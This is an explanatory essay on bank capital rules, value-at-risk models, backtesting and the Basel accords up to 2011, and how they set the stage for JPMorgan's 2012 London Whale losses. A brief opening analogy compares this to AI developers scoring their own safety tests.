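# Banks' internal risk models, the 2012 JPMorgan London Whale losses, and AI developers that assess their own risks

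## Bank capital, value-at-risk and credit derivatives

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The trades belonged to the Chief Investment Office (CIO), a unit whose main job was to invest about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. In January 2012 the CIO breached its limit on a risk measure called value-at-risk. Later that month it began calculating the measure with a new model, which roughly halved the reported figure. By the end of March it had tripled its position, from $51 billion to $157 billion of insured debt. Competitors noticed, and the press nicknamed one of its traders the "London Whale". *A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017) describes a string of bad collective decisions by the organisation, rather than the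 rogue trader that the nickname suggests.

JPMorgan itself developed the model that halved its value-at-risk figure. Large banks build such models to manage their trading. Since 1996, international rules have also let them use the results, with a supervisor's approval, to calculate how much capital they must hold. The companies that train the most capable AI systems are in a similar position because they design and score many of the tests of whether their own systems are dangerous.

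### Capital and risk-weighted assets

A bank funds itself partly with money it owes, such as deposits and bonds, and partly with money that belongs to its owners. The owners' part is its capital. People often picture capital as a pile of cash in a vault, but it is a source of funds, and the bank has lent or invested it along with everything else. Its use is that nobody can demand it back, so it can absorb losses. Take a bank with $100 billion of assets:

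| What the bank owns | $ billion | How the bank funds it | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 60 | Deposits | 75 |
| Government bonds | 30 | Other debt | 17 |
| Trading positions | 10 | Capital | 8 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

If the assets lose $5 billion, capital falls to $3 billion and the bank can still repay everyone it owes. If they lose $10 billion, the owners have nothing left and the depositors and other creditors are short by $2 billion.

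The capital a bank needs depends on what it owns, because company loans default more often than government bonds. Regulators therefore scale each asset by its risk and add up the results to get risk-weighted assets (RWA). Suppose the $60 billion of loans count in full, the government bonds count for nothing, and the bank's own model puts the trading positions at $20 billion. (This figure can exceed the $10 billion on the balance sheet because a derivative that costs little to enter can lose a great deal.) RWA is then $80 billion. If the rules require capital of 8% of RWA, the bank needs $6.4 billion.

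If the bank then adopts a model that halves the trading figure to $10 billion, its RWA drops to $70 billion and its required capital to $5.6 billion. Its holdings are the same, but it now has $800 million of spare capital. It could return that money to its owners and borrow the same amount instead. If owners expect 10% a year and lenders accept 4%, this would save $48 million a year before tax. Or it could keep the $800 million and make another $10 billion of company loans. The bank therefore benefits financially from a lower RWA figure, whether or not the risk has fallen.

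### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. It is a quantile of the distribution of losses. The 99% one-day VaR is the smallest amount x for which the probability of losing no more than x in a day is at least 99%. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from the main financial centres agree common standards, calls VaR "the worst expected loss" at a given confidence level in the *Market risk terminology* section of its rulebook. This wording is slightly misleading because, at the 99% level, worse losses are expected on the remaining 1% of days.

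Suppose a portfolio's daily results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million. In a normal distribution, 95% of outcomes lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the average, and 99% lie above the point 2.33 standard deviations below it. The one-day VaR is therefore about $16.4 million at 95% and $23.3 million at 99%. The portfolio should lose more than $16.4 million on about one trading day in twenty, or twelve to thirteen days a year, and more than $23.3 million on two or three days a year.

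The bank can't observe the standard deviation, so it has to estimate it, usually from past prices, along with how much its positions tend to move together. If its model puts the standard deviation at $5 million, the 99% VaR falls to $11.6 million, even though the portfolio is as risky as before. The estimate is especially uncertain for new products. Valérian notes that the credit indices the CIO traded were so recent that their VaR was difficult to calculate.

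Even a correct VaR doesn't measure how large losses can be beyond its threshold. If a position earns $3 million on 199 days out of 200 and loses $500 million on the other, its 99% VaR shows no loss, because the loss occurs on fewer than 1% of days. Selling insurance against rare events produces this pattern of returns, as does much of credit trading. A bank that minimises VaR for a given profit will tend to favour such positions. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) listed the incentive to take on this "tail risk" among the failings of the VaR-based rules.

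Expected shortfall measures those bad days by averaging the losses in the worst cases. For the normally distributed portfolio, it is about $20.6 million over the worst 5% of days, $23.4 million over the worst 2.5% and $26.7 million over the worst 1%. For the position with the rare $500 million loss, it is about $98 million over the worst 2.5% of days, although the 99% VaR was zero. In May 2012, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall in the capital rules, and the Committee later settled on the 97.5% level. For the normally distributed portfolio, expected shortfall at that level is almost the same as the 99% VaR ($23.4 million against $23.3 million), so the change makes much difference only where large losses are more common than the normal distribution implies.

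Neither measure, calculated over one day, includes the cost of exiting the position. A one-day figure is a fair guide to a bank's possible losses if it can sell within a day. Suppose instead that it needs fifty days and has to carry the whole position until the end. If the daily results are independent, the standard deviation over the period is about seven times the daily one (the square root of fifty), and the 99% VaR is $165 million instead of $23.3 million. Capital rules before the 2008 financial crisis assumed that banks could exit or hedge any trading position within ten days. The Basel Committee wrote that the crisis "proved this assumption to be false", because banks had to hold positions for much longer than they had expected and lost heavily. Even the fifty-day figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the bank's own selling doesn't move the price, as it does when the bank holds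 a large part of the market.

### Backtesting

A VaR figure is a prediction that anyone with the daily results can check. A day on which the loss exceeds the VaR reported beforehand is called an exception, and backtesting compares the number of exceptions with the number expected if the model is accurate. A 99% VaR should produce about two exceptions in 200 days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made this count the standard check on models that banks use for capital, applied to the most recent twelve months, or about 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put a model in a green zone, where the supervisor has no particular reason to worry. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where the result could come from a good model or a bad one. Ten or more put it in a red zone, because an accurate model would almost never produce that many.

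The wide middle zone is an admission that the test is weak. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the version now in force, gives the odds. A supervisor who rejects models at a low count will throw out accurate ones by bad luck, and one who waits for a high count will accept models that cover too few days:

| Supervisor rejects the model at | Chance of rejecting an accurate 99% model | Chance of accepting a model that covers only 98% of days | Chance of accepting a model that covers only 97% |
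|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

If daily results are normally distributed, a VaR model that covers 97% of days when it should cover 99% understates the risk by about a fifth, because it places VaR 1.88 standard deviations from the average instead of 2.33.

Backtesting is much better at detecting gross errors, but it takes time. If a bank halved a correct 99% VaR, normally distributed results would produce an exception about every eighth trading day. Five exceptions would take about two months, during which the portfolio could change a great deal. It is also debatable which results to compare with VaR. Actual results include fees and the effects of trading during the day, which the model is not designed to predict, and steady fee income can hide losses that would otherwise count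 as exceptions. Supervisors now require banks to test both actual results and the hypothetical results of leaving the previous evening's positions unchanged, and to use the higher count of exceptions.

### Credit default swaps, indices and tranches

The contracts behind JPMorgan's losses were mostly forms of insurance on company debt. In a credit default swap, the buyer of protection pays a regular fee and the seller agrees to cover the loss if a named company defaults. Traders quote the yearly fee, called the spread, in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the amount of debt covered (the notional value). A buyer who covers $1 billion of debt at 150 basis points pays $15 million a year. If the company defaults and its bonds are worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller owes $600 million.

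Most of these contracts end without a default, but traders make or lose money on them well before they end, as the spread moves. Suppose the company's prospects worsen and new buyers have to pay 200 basis points. The earlier buyer locked in 150 and so saves $5 million a year. Over a five-year contract, that saving is worth up to $25 million, though somewhat less in practice because later savings are worth less today and a default would end them. The seller has lost as much as the buyer has gained. A trader who has bought protection is short risk and gains when credit worsens, while one who has sold protection is long risk and gains when credit improves. These terms are useful because the market quotes some of these products by spread and others by price, which move in opposite directions.

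A credit index bundles many such swaps into one contract. On an index of 125 equally weighted companies, $1 billion of notional value puts $8 million on each. One default with the same recovery costs the seller $4.8 million, and the contract continues with the other 124. An index lets a bank take a position on corporate credit in general, or insure itself against a general downturn, without picking companies. A tranche is a slice of the losses on an index. The seller of protection on the first 3% of a $1 billion index covers the first $30 million of losses. Six defaults would cost that seller $28.8 million, and a seventh would exhaust the tranche and pass the remaining loss to the next one. A tranche's value depends heavily on whether companies tend to fail one at a time or all together, which is hard to estimate from a history with few defaults.

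The notional value of a book of these contracts is by itself a poor measure of its risk, because a bank can be long risk on one index and short risk on another. The bank uses a model to estimate how far the two positions offset each other. For example, suppose the positions each have a daily standard deviation of $10 million. If the bank's model assumes that the two indices have a correlation of 0.5 (where 1 means that they move in step), the combined 99% VaR is $23.3 million. If it assumes 0.9, the VaR is $10.4 million. Changing this assumption cuts the reported risk by more than half, even though the positions are the same. Basis risk is the risk that the two sides of a hedge will not move together.

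These markets also had few large traders, which made big positions expensive to close. According to Valérian, four American banks held 90% of the market in credit default swaps and their indices in the late 2000s, and JPMorgan was the largest of them. A bank that is short risk closes its position by selling protection. When it is one of the few big traders, its selling pushes the spread down, which cuts the value of the protection it still holds. On $10 billion of five-year contracts, each basis point is worth up to $5 million, so a bank that moved the spread by 20 basis points while closing such a position could lose tens of millions of dollars.

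### The conflict of interest

A bank that reports a higher value-at-risk (VaR) has to hold more capital. Under the 1996 formula, as summarised by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, the requirement was normally three times the average VaR of the past sixty business days, so reducing the average VaR by one dollar reduced the required capital by three dollars. Inside the bank, a trading unit that reports a higher VaR reaches its risk limit sooner and must cut its positions or ask for permission to keep them. At both levels, the party that measures the risk is also the one constrained by a high VaR.

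This matters even if nobody falsifies anything. A risk model contains dozens of choices, such as how many years of prices to use or what correlation to assume, and many of them have several defensible answers. People who are worse off when the risk estimate is high will look harder for mistakes in the choices that raise it than in those that lower it.

There are still serious arguments for letting banks measure their own risk. Banks know their positions better than any supervisor does, their owners lose first if the model is wrong, and a uniform formula can fail to account for a genuine hedge. The Basel Committee also saw the incentive problem in 1996 and intended backtesting to counter it. A model with too many exceptions would receive a higher capital multiplier, large enough in principle to bring it back to the 99% standard.

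This roughly works for small errors. If results are normally distributed, a model that covers 98% of days needs its VaR raised by about 14%, and in the Basel Committee's current table five exceptions raise the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70, or 13%. But the multiplier stops at 2.00, a third above its starting value. A bank that reported half its true risk and landed in the red zone would, after the full penalty, hold a third less capital than an accurate measurement would require. The supervisor can also forbid the model altogether and make the bank use the standardised approach, the formula that regulators set for everyone. By 2013, however, the Basel Committee had concluded that supervisors often had no "credible option" of withdrawing a model that performed badly, because the standardised figure for the same portfolio could be so much higher than the model's.

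## How the Basel rules came to rely on banks' own models, 1988 to 2011

The first international capital rules made no use of banks' own risk estimates. In July 1988 the supervisors on the Basel Committee agreed that large international banks should hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, and they fixed the weights themselves. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) had two aims: to make the banking system sounder, and to reduce the advantage that banks in some countries gained from laxer rules. It used only five weights, from 0 to 100%, and most lending fell under one of these four:

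| Loan of $100 million to | Usual weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The government of an OECD country (mostly rich democracies) | 0% | none |
| A bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Homeowners, fully secured by mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| A private company | 100% | $8 million |

A supervisor could check these figures against the balance sheet without relying on the bank's opinion of its borrowers, but the weights were crude. The Committee spoke of "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks against using the weights to price their loans. A loan to the safest company needed as much capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy, although the riskier loan paid far more interest. A bank that wanted the most income from its capital would therefore sell the safe loan and keep the risky one. Critics called this regulatory capital arbitrage, and Hall, in *Basel II*, counted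 it among the reasons the accord was failing to work as intended. The rules on promises to lend had a similar loophole. A bank needed capital against an unused credit line of more than a year but none against a shorter one, so banks wrote lines that lasted 364 days.

The accord also dealt almost entirely with credit risk, the risk that a borrower fails to pay. A bank could hold thirty-year government bonds with no capital behind them, although a rise of one percentage point in interest rates cuts their price by more than a tenth. In April 1993 the Committee proposed to fill this gap with fixed capital requirements for trading positions. The largest banks were already measuring their trading risk with their own models, and they asked to use those instead.

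### JPMorgan and RiskMetrics

JPMorgan did more than any other bank to make VaR the industry's standard measure. Dennis Weatherstone, who became its chairman in 1990, wanted a one-page report at 4:15 every afternoon showing how much the bank might lose over the next day. To produce it, the staff had to put bonds, currencies and shares on a common scale, so they used VaR. In October 1994 JPMorgan published its method under the name RiskMetrics and gave away the daily data on volatilities and correlations that other firms needed to run it.

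RiskMetrics starts by estimating how much each market price moves. Its estimate of the daily variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 94% of the previous day's estimate plus 6% of the square of the latest price change. It then combines the bank's positions using the correlations between prices, assumes a normal distribution and multiplies the resulting standard deviation by 1.65 to get a one-day VaR at 95%.

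Because the estimate gives so much weight to recent days, it rises and falls quickly. If a portfolio with an estimated standard deviation of $10 million gains or loses $5 million a day for 21 trading days, about a month, the estimate falls to about $6.7 million. The reported risk drops by a third even though the positions haven't changed.

### The 1996 market-risk amendment

In April 1995, six months after JPMorgan published RiskMetrics, the Basel Committee proposed to let banks calculate their capital for market risk with their own models. The Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) described this as a response to the industry's request. The final version came out in January 1996, for use by the end of 1997. Banks outside the United States could choose between a model and the fixed charges, now called the standardised approach. But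 the three US federal bank supervisors' *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 1996) required any bank with a significant trading business to use its own VaR model.

The Committee let banks use any type of model that captured all their material risks, but it fixed what the model had to estimate. The text published by the BIS called for a 99% VaR over ten trading days, calculated every day from at least one year of price data. A bank could work out a one-day VaR and multiply it by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. Its capital charge was then the larger of two amounts:

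charge = max(latest VaR, m × average VaR over the past 60 business days), where m is at least 3

The latest VaR determines the charge only if it exceeds three times the recent average, which is rare. For the portfolio in the previous section, with a daily standard deviation of $10 million, the one-day VaR at 99% is $23.3 million. The ten-day VaR is $73.6 million, and three times that is $221 million. To add this to its other risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies it by 12.5 (the inverse of 8%), which gives about $2.8 billion.

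Each of these steps is a multiplication, so any error in the standard deviation changes the charge by the same proportion. If the bank's model puts the standard deviation at $5 million, the charge is $110 million. The sixty-day average delays the reduction slightly. The bank would still need $166 million thirty business days after adopting the new model, and only half the original sum after sixty.

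The banks' main complaint was about the multiplier. Some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Basel Committee answered that VaR covers ten days while losses can build up for much longer, and it listed five weaknesses in the models themselves:

- Large price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies.
- Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly.
- The models use positions at the end of the day and miss trading within it.
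- They cannot capture exceptional events.
- They value complex products with simplifying assumptions.

Under the square-root rule, tripling a ten-day VaR is equivalent to extending its horizon to ninety trading days. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* defended such a multiplier as simple to apply, since nobody has to model events that have not yet happened. It also noted that a one-year horizon would imply a factor of five.

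The Committee made concessions on other points. It had first wanted banks to add up their VaR for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, as if the worst could happen in all of them at once. The final rules let a bank use its own estimates of the correlations between these markets if its supervisor accepted the method. For a bank with a ten-day VaR of $50 million on interest rates and $50 million on currencies, the charge is $300 million if the two are added and $212 million if the model treats them as uncorrelated. Yet the same rules required banks to test their portfolios against past crises, because some correlations had come close to 1 or −1 for days during the 1987 stock market crash and the 1994 bond sell-off.

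The Committee also dropped a limit that tied modelled capital for specific risk to the standardised result. Specific risk is the risk that one company's bonds or shares fall for reasons particular to that company. Banks had produced little evidence that their models captured it for debt, so in January 1996 the Committee ruled that the modelled charge for specific risk could not be less than half the standardised charge. *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* removed this floor in September 1997. It instead set conditions on the quality of the model and applied a multiplier of four to specific risk until the bank could show that the model covered defaults. Regulators returned to the idea of a floor twenty years later, in a much broader form.

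The one-year minimum for price data was a compromise. The Basel Committee noted that with a shorter period, a long stretch of stable markets could lead to a "very low measure of risk", while with a longer one, the measure would react slowly to new conditions. Banks could give recent days more weight as long as the average age of the data was at least six months. The standard daily setting in RiskMetrics gives an average age of about 17 trading days. A bank that used it for its own limits therefore needed a version that gave older data more weight to calculate its capital requirement.

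The amendment also set rules for who approved, ran and checked the model. A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval, and the supervisor could insist on a trial period first. A unit that was independent of the traders and reported directly to senior management had to measure the risk. The bank had to use the same model in its daily business as it used for capital, and to keep the link between the model and its trading limits consistent over time. Its internal auditors had to review the whole system regularly, ideally once a year, including how the bank validated any significant change in its risk measurement.

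### How often an accurate model fails the backtest

The Committee's other safeguard was backtesting. It used the binomial distribution to place the boundaries of the yellow and red zones at five and ten exceptions. If a 99% VaR is accurate and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. This gives 8.1% for no exceptions, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. Together they come to 89.2%, and the remainder is the chance of about 11%, given earlier, that an accurate model lands outside the green zone. Among twenty banks with accurate models, about two would do so in a typical year.

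Each exception beyond the fourth raised the multiplier, from 3.4 at five to 3.85 at nine and 4 at ten or more. The example portfolio's charge would rise from $221 million to $250 million at five exceptions and $294 million at ten.

In the yellow zone, the Basel Committee required a bank to show that its model was sound if it wanted to avoid the increase. The Committee said it did not want to penalise bad luck, and it told supervisors that an unexpected burst of volatility was a weaker reason for a penalty than a fault the bank could correct. Even in the red zone, where the increase was meant to be automatic, it allowed for rare cases in which a sudden change in the markets had produced all the exceptions at once. These allowances are reasonable for an accurate model, but a model that understates risk is also likely to produce most of its exceptions in turbulent markets. A supervisor who sees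 ten exceptions in one month can't easily tell whether the model is at fault or the bank was unlucky.

Supporters thought the gain in accuracy was worth these difficulties. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, argued that internal models would bring capital closer to banks' true exposures than a uniform formula could. They also expected the published results to help supervisors and investors compare risk between banks and over time. That benefit depends on whether different banks' models produce similar estimates for similar positions. The Committee made it possible to check this by requiring every bank that used a model to be able to run it on a test portfolio chosen by supervisors. However, large comparisons of this kind were published only after the 2008 crisis.

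### The precommitment proposal

Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, proposed that regulators stop relying on the model's output. The Federal Reserve asked for comments on their idea in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), which appeared that July in the same issue of the government's official journal as the Federal Reserve's proposal to adopt the Basel rules. A bank would name the largest trading loss it expected over a period such as the next three months, and hold that much capital. It could choose any method to arrive at the figure. If it lost more, it would pay a penalty that grew with the excess.

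The penalty gives the bank a reason to be accurate. Let c be the cost of holding one more dollar of capital for the period, and p the fine for each dollar of loss above the commitment. Committing another dollar costs c for certain and saves p if the loss turns out to be larger than the commitment. A bank that minimises its expected costs will raise its commitment until

c = p × probability that the loss exceeds the commitment

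If capital costs six percentage points a year more than debt, as in the previous section, the extra cost is 1.5% a quarter. A regulator who wants losses to exceed the commitment in only 1% of quarters would therefore set the fine at $1.50 for each dollar of excess. A bank with a daily standard deviation of $10 million would then commit about $185 million for a quarter of 63 trading days. Committing half as much would save it $1.4 million in capital costs but raise its expected fines from $0.4 million to $7.2 million. Under the Basel formula, by contrast, a bank that halves its VaR saves on capital immediately and faces a limited penalty later, if enough exceptions occur and the supervisor acts on them.

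The Federal Reserve acknowledged that backtests had little power to detect models that substantially underestimated losses. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) added that a one-day VaR extended to a longer period ignores how managers respond to losses, so it overstates the risk at a bank that can cut its positions quickly and understates it at one with poor controls. A commitment by the bank's management could take into account both its ability to cut positions and the quality of its controls.

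The weak point of precommitment was the fine. A bank close to failure has little reason to fear one, because the regulator cannot collect it if the bank fails, so the Federal Reserve asked whether only well-capitalised banks should be eligible. Even for those banks, the fine would fall due just after a large loss, when they could least afford it. A bank that expected the supervisor to waive the fine would have less reason to commit enough capital. Precommitment also needs a trustworthy measure of the loss, but banks value many of their own trading positions, and the Federal Reserve asked whether supervisors could reliably tell when a bank had broken its commitment. A group of New York banks tried the approach in a pilot study, but regulators never adopted it.

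### The academic critique of 2001

In January 2001 the Basel Committee published plans for a new accord, Basel II, which would let banks use their own risk estimates for loans as well as for trading. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, urged the Committee to "reconsider before it is too late". The seven researchers, five of them at the London School of Economics, welcomed stronger supervision and accepted that capital should follow risk more closely, but they objected to using VaR to achieve this.

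Their broadest argument was that VaR models treat market risk as independent of what banks do, when it partly depends on their actions. When prices fall and volatility rises, VaR goes up at many banks at once. Banks short of capital then have to sell, which pushes prices down further, and the banks that might have bought face the same constraint. In simulations by some of the same researchers, VaR rules made price falls deeper and longer, and could shut down a market that would otherwise have kept working.

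The historical evidence for this was weaker. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, as banks, hedge funds and companies that had made the same bet all tried to exit it. The researchers' other example, the 1987 crash, happened a decade before the VaR rules took effect. Both episodes support the claim that similar trading strategies make a crisis worse, but neither isolates the effect of regulation.

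Their criticism of VaR as a measurement was easier to check. A bank can use options to move losses beyond the VaR threshold and hold less capital without breaking the rules. VaR can also penalise diversification. For example, two bonds might each have a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million. The 99% VaR of each is zero, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1.6%, so the VaR of the two together is $100 million. A bank that adds up the VaR of its units may therefore be wrong to treat the total as an upper limit on its overall VaR.

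The most damaging criticism of letting banks choose their model was that different models gave very different results. In tests that Daníelsson had published in 2000, VaR estimates from common methods differed by a factor of up to five. The method behind RiskMetrics did worst, and none was clearly best. If the results of two acceptable models differed by that much on the example portfolio, the bank would need $221 million of capital under one and $44 million under the other, and could report either figure without making a false statement. Forecasts were also more precise with about ten years of price history, but Daníelsson and colleagues observed that the one-year minimum had in practice become a maximum.

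Finally, the researchers worried about who would check the models. Banks could hire large teams of statisticians to build them, and credit models were far more complex than the market-risk models supervisors had dealt with until then. The researchers thought supervisors in rich countries might be able to keep up, but those in poorer countries probably could not.

### Banks' own estimates for loans

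The Committee went ahead in 2004, and the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006) brought the new rules together in one text. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version it also estimates the share of the loan it would lose, and how much the borrower would owe by then. The Committee kept control of the formula that turns these estimates into capital, including the correlation between borrowers. The formula is meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. For a loan of $100 million to a large company, with a term of two and a half years and a loss of 45% on default, it gives these results (before a general increase of 6%):

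| Bank's estimate of the yearly default probability | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.4 million |
| 0.5% | $5.6 million |
| 1% | $7.4 million |
| 2% | $9.2 million |
| 5% | $12.0 million |

This largely removed banks' old reason to sell safe loans and keep risky ones, since loans to the safest borrowers now needed less than a third of the $8 million in capital that the 1988 accord required. But a bank's own estimates now had a large effect on its capital requirement. Lowering the estimated probability of default from 1% to 0.5% reduced the requirement by a quarter, and halving the estimated loss on default halved it.

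Such estimates are also much harder to check than a VaR, because a loan portfolio produces only one default rate a year, while a trading desk produces 250 daily results. Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers, each with a true 1% chance of defaulting in a given year. The bank should expect two defaults a year, but even if defaults are independent, it will see one or none in about 40% of years. In those years, an estimate of 0.5% would look right or even too cautious. Defaults actually cluster in recessions, so a bank can have a long run of good years before it discovers that its estimate was too low.

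Taylor and Goodhart (2004), in *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system*, weighed the gain in accuracy against the rise in required capital during recessions. Default probabilities rise in a recession, so banks need more capital just as losses are reducing it. If a bank's estimated default probability for the loan in the table doubles from 1% to 2%, the bank needs 24% more capital against that loan or has to lend less.

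### The 2008 crisis and Basel 2.5

The crisis that began in mid-2007 tested the trading rules first. American commercial banks had used VaR models for their trading capital for about a decade, but had not yet moved to the ratings-based approach for loans. In its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework*, first issued in July 2009, the Basel Committee identified trading books as an important source of both the losses and the earlier build-up of debt. It said a main reason was that the 1996 rules did not capture some key risks.

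One of these was default. Banks had turned loans into securities and placed many of them in their trading books, where capital depended on how much prices moved from day to day. A $100 million loan to a company needed $8 million of capital, but a $100 million security with a daily standard deviation of $100,000 needed at most about $2.9 million, even with the higher multiplier for specific risk. The security's price could be steady for years and then collapse when borrowers stopped paying, and a model fitted to the steady years would show little risk. The years before the crisis were also unusually calm, so the one-year window produced the low estimates of risk that the Committee had warned of in 1996.

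This was a failure of what the models covered, and it would have occurred even if every bank had applied its model honestly. Fixed rules fared badly too where they relied on credit ratings, because the agencies had given top ratings to many of the securities that lost the most. The Committee responded by adding four measures to the existing VaR charge, in a package known as Basel 2.5:

| Measure | What it covers | Who calculates it |
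|---|---|---|
| Stressed VaR | Ten-day losses on today's positions, using prices from a year of severe market stress | The bank's model |
| Incremental risk charge | Defaults and rating changes over a year, for ordinary bonds and credit derivatives | The bank's model |
| Securitisation charges | Most securities made from pools of loans | Regulators' fixed formula |
| Comprehensive risk measure | Index tranches and similar products, with their hedges, over a year | The bank's model, above a floor |

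Stressed VaR made capital requirements depend less on whether markets had recently been calm. Under South Africa's banking regulations, as reproduced by Acts Online, the new total is the old charge plus a second one calculated the same way from stressed VaR. If the example portfolio has a standard deviation of $10 million in current markets and $25 million in the stress year, its charge rises from $221 million to about $772 million. But the bank's model still produces both charges, so a change that halves the measured risk in both periods now cuts the total by $386 million, compared with $110 million under the old rule.

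The comprehensive risk measure (CRM) was an exception to the fixed securitisation charges. Banks that traded index tranches argued that a fixed formula would ignore their hedges, and the Committee let them model the portfolio as a whole. The model had to estimate the loss that the portfolio should exceed in only one year out of a thousand, including losses from defaults, spread movements and changes in correlation. This was hard to estimate because the products had existed for only about ten years. In June 2010 the Committee added a floor of 8% of the standardised charge, so a bank could still use its model to cut the requirement by up to 92%.

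Three of the four additions relied on banks' own models, and they covered products that were harder to model than those covered in 1996. The Committee wanted Basel 2.5 in force by the end of 2011, but American regulators applied it from January 2013. JPMorgan therefore reported under the older rules throughout 2012 while preparing for much higher capital requirements on its credit derivatives.

### The 2011 guidance on model risk

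The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, set out how banks that used their own models should check them internally. It was published on 4 April 2011 and remained the American standard until regulators replaced it in April 2026. It covered every quantitative model in a bank, including those used for pricing, limits and capital. It identified two sources of risk, which were errors in a model and the use of a sound model for a purpose it does not suit.

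The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. These critics need the technical skill to find the model's faults, enough standing in the bank to make others act, and no reason to want a particular answer. The two agencies did not expect effective challenge from the traders and managers who use a model, writing that such people "are less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them".

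Validation therefore had to be done by people who had not built the model and had no stake in whether it passed. They had to validate it before the bank first used it, and again after any material change. If they found serious deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, except under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If they could not finish in time, for example because there was too little data, the bank had to tell senior management and control the risk in other ways.

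The agencies divided validation into three parts. Validators first examine the model's design, including its assumptions and data, and test how its results change with different inputs. Once the model is running, they monitor whether it still suits the bank's positions and whether its code follows the design. The agencies described spreadsheets and other user-built tools as particularly prone to error, and they wanted controls to prevent unapproved changes to a model's code. Finally, validators compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, such as through backtesting.

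The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended that a bank revising a model test the old and new versions side by side against actual results. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. This test is strong when a new VaR model reports much lower figures than the old one. Over sixty trading days, an accurate 95% VaR should produce about three exceptions. If results are normally distributed, a model that reports half as much would produce about twelve. The bank can run both versions on past positions and prices before it switches.

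Under SR 11-7, each bank decided how much testing was enough. The guidance set no pass mark, and the validators were the bank's own employees or people it had hired. The agencies said they would judge independence by "actions and outcomes" rather than by the organisation chart, so a supervisor had to examine a particular validation to know whether it was genuine. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office changed its VaR model almost ten months after the guidance was issued.

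## The breached limit and the new value-at-risk model, to January 2012

JPMorgan made the Chief Investment Office (CIO) a separate unit under Ina Drew in 2005, and it began trading credit derivatives the following year. The trades were meant to hedge the bank's lending, since credit protection gains value when companies get into trouble and lenders lose money. The CIO called these positions its Synthetic Credit Portfolio (SCP). The portfolio was "synthetic" because it held derivatives on company debt instead of the debt itself.

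Most of the detail about the SCP comes from two inquiries. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) drew on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. Several former employees in London declined to be interviewed and lived where the Subcommittee could not subpoena them, so for their side it relied partly on the bank's notes of its own interviews, parts of which bank representatives read aloud. JPMorgan's management task force, led by the senior executive Michael Cavanagh, had published its report two months earlier, on 16 January 2013. Its appendix on the VaR model describes the spreadsheets in the most detail, but it is the bank's account of its own mistakes.

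### A hedge without a written purpose

A bank can judge whether a hedge works only if it knows which assets the hedge protects and how much the hedge should gain if they lose value. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the SCP's purpose was undocumented, unclear and subject to change. So nobody could look up how large the portfolio was supposed to be, or show that a particular trade had made it a worse hedge.

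Protection also costs money even when nothing goes wrong. The CIO's traders reduced this cost by selling protection on safer companies and buying it on riskier ones. If protection on $1 billion of risky debt costs 600 basis points a year, or $60 million, a trader can cover the whole cost by selling protection on $6 billion of safer debt at 100 basis points. The hedge then seems free, but the book holds $7 billion of contracts, and its value depends on how the two markets move relative to each other.

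The SCP made about $1 billion in 2009 and $453 million in 2011. Most of the 2011 profit came from a single bet on corporate bankruptcies, which paid about $400 million after American Airlines' parent company filed for bankruptcy that November. The SCP's net notional value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011.

### The order to cut risk-weighted assets

Near the end of 2011, JPMorgan's senior management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA) ahead of the Basel 2.5 rules. The SCP was an obvious candidate for reduction because the rules were particularly severe on credit derivatives.

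The simplest way to cut RWA is to close positions, but the CIO estimated that reducing the book by about a third would cost roughly $500 million. The CIO was such a large participant in some of these markets that its own trades would move prices against it.

An internal email of 22 December 2011 outlined another way to reduce RWA, which was to change the models. The CIO hoped to cut RWA by $13 billion, including $7 billion through model changes. At a capital requirement of 8%, cutting RWA by $7 billion frees $560 million of capital. If capital costs six percentage points a year more than debt, as in the earlier example, this saves the bank about $34 million a year without requiring it to sell anything at a loss.

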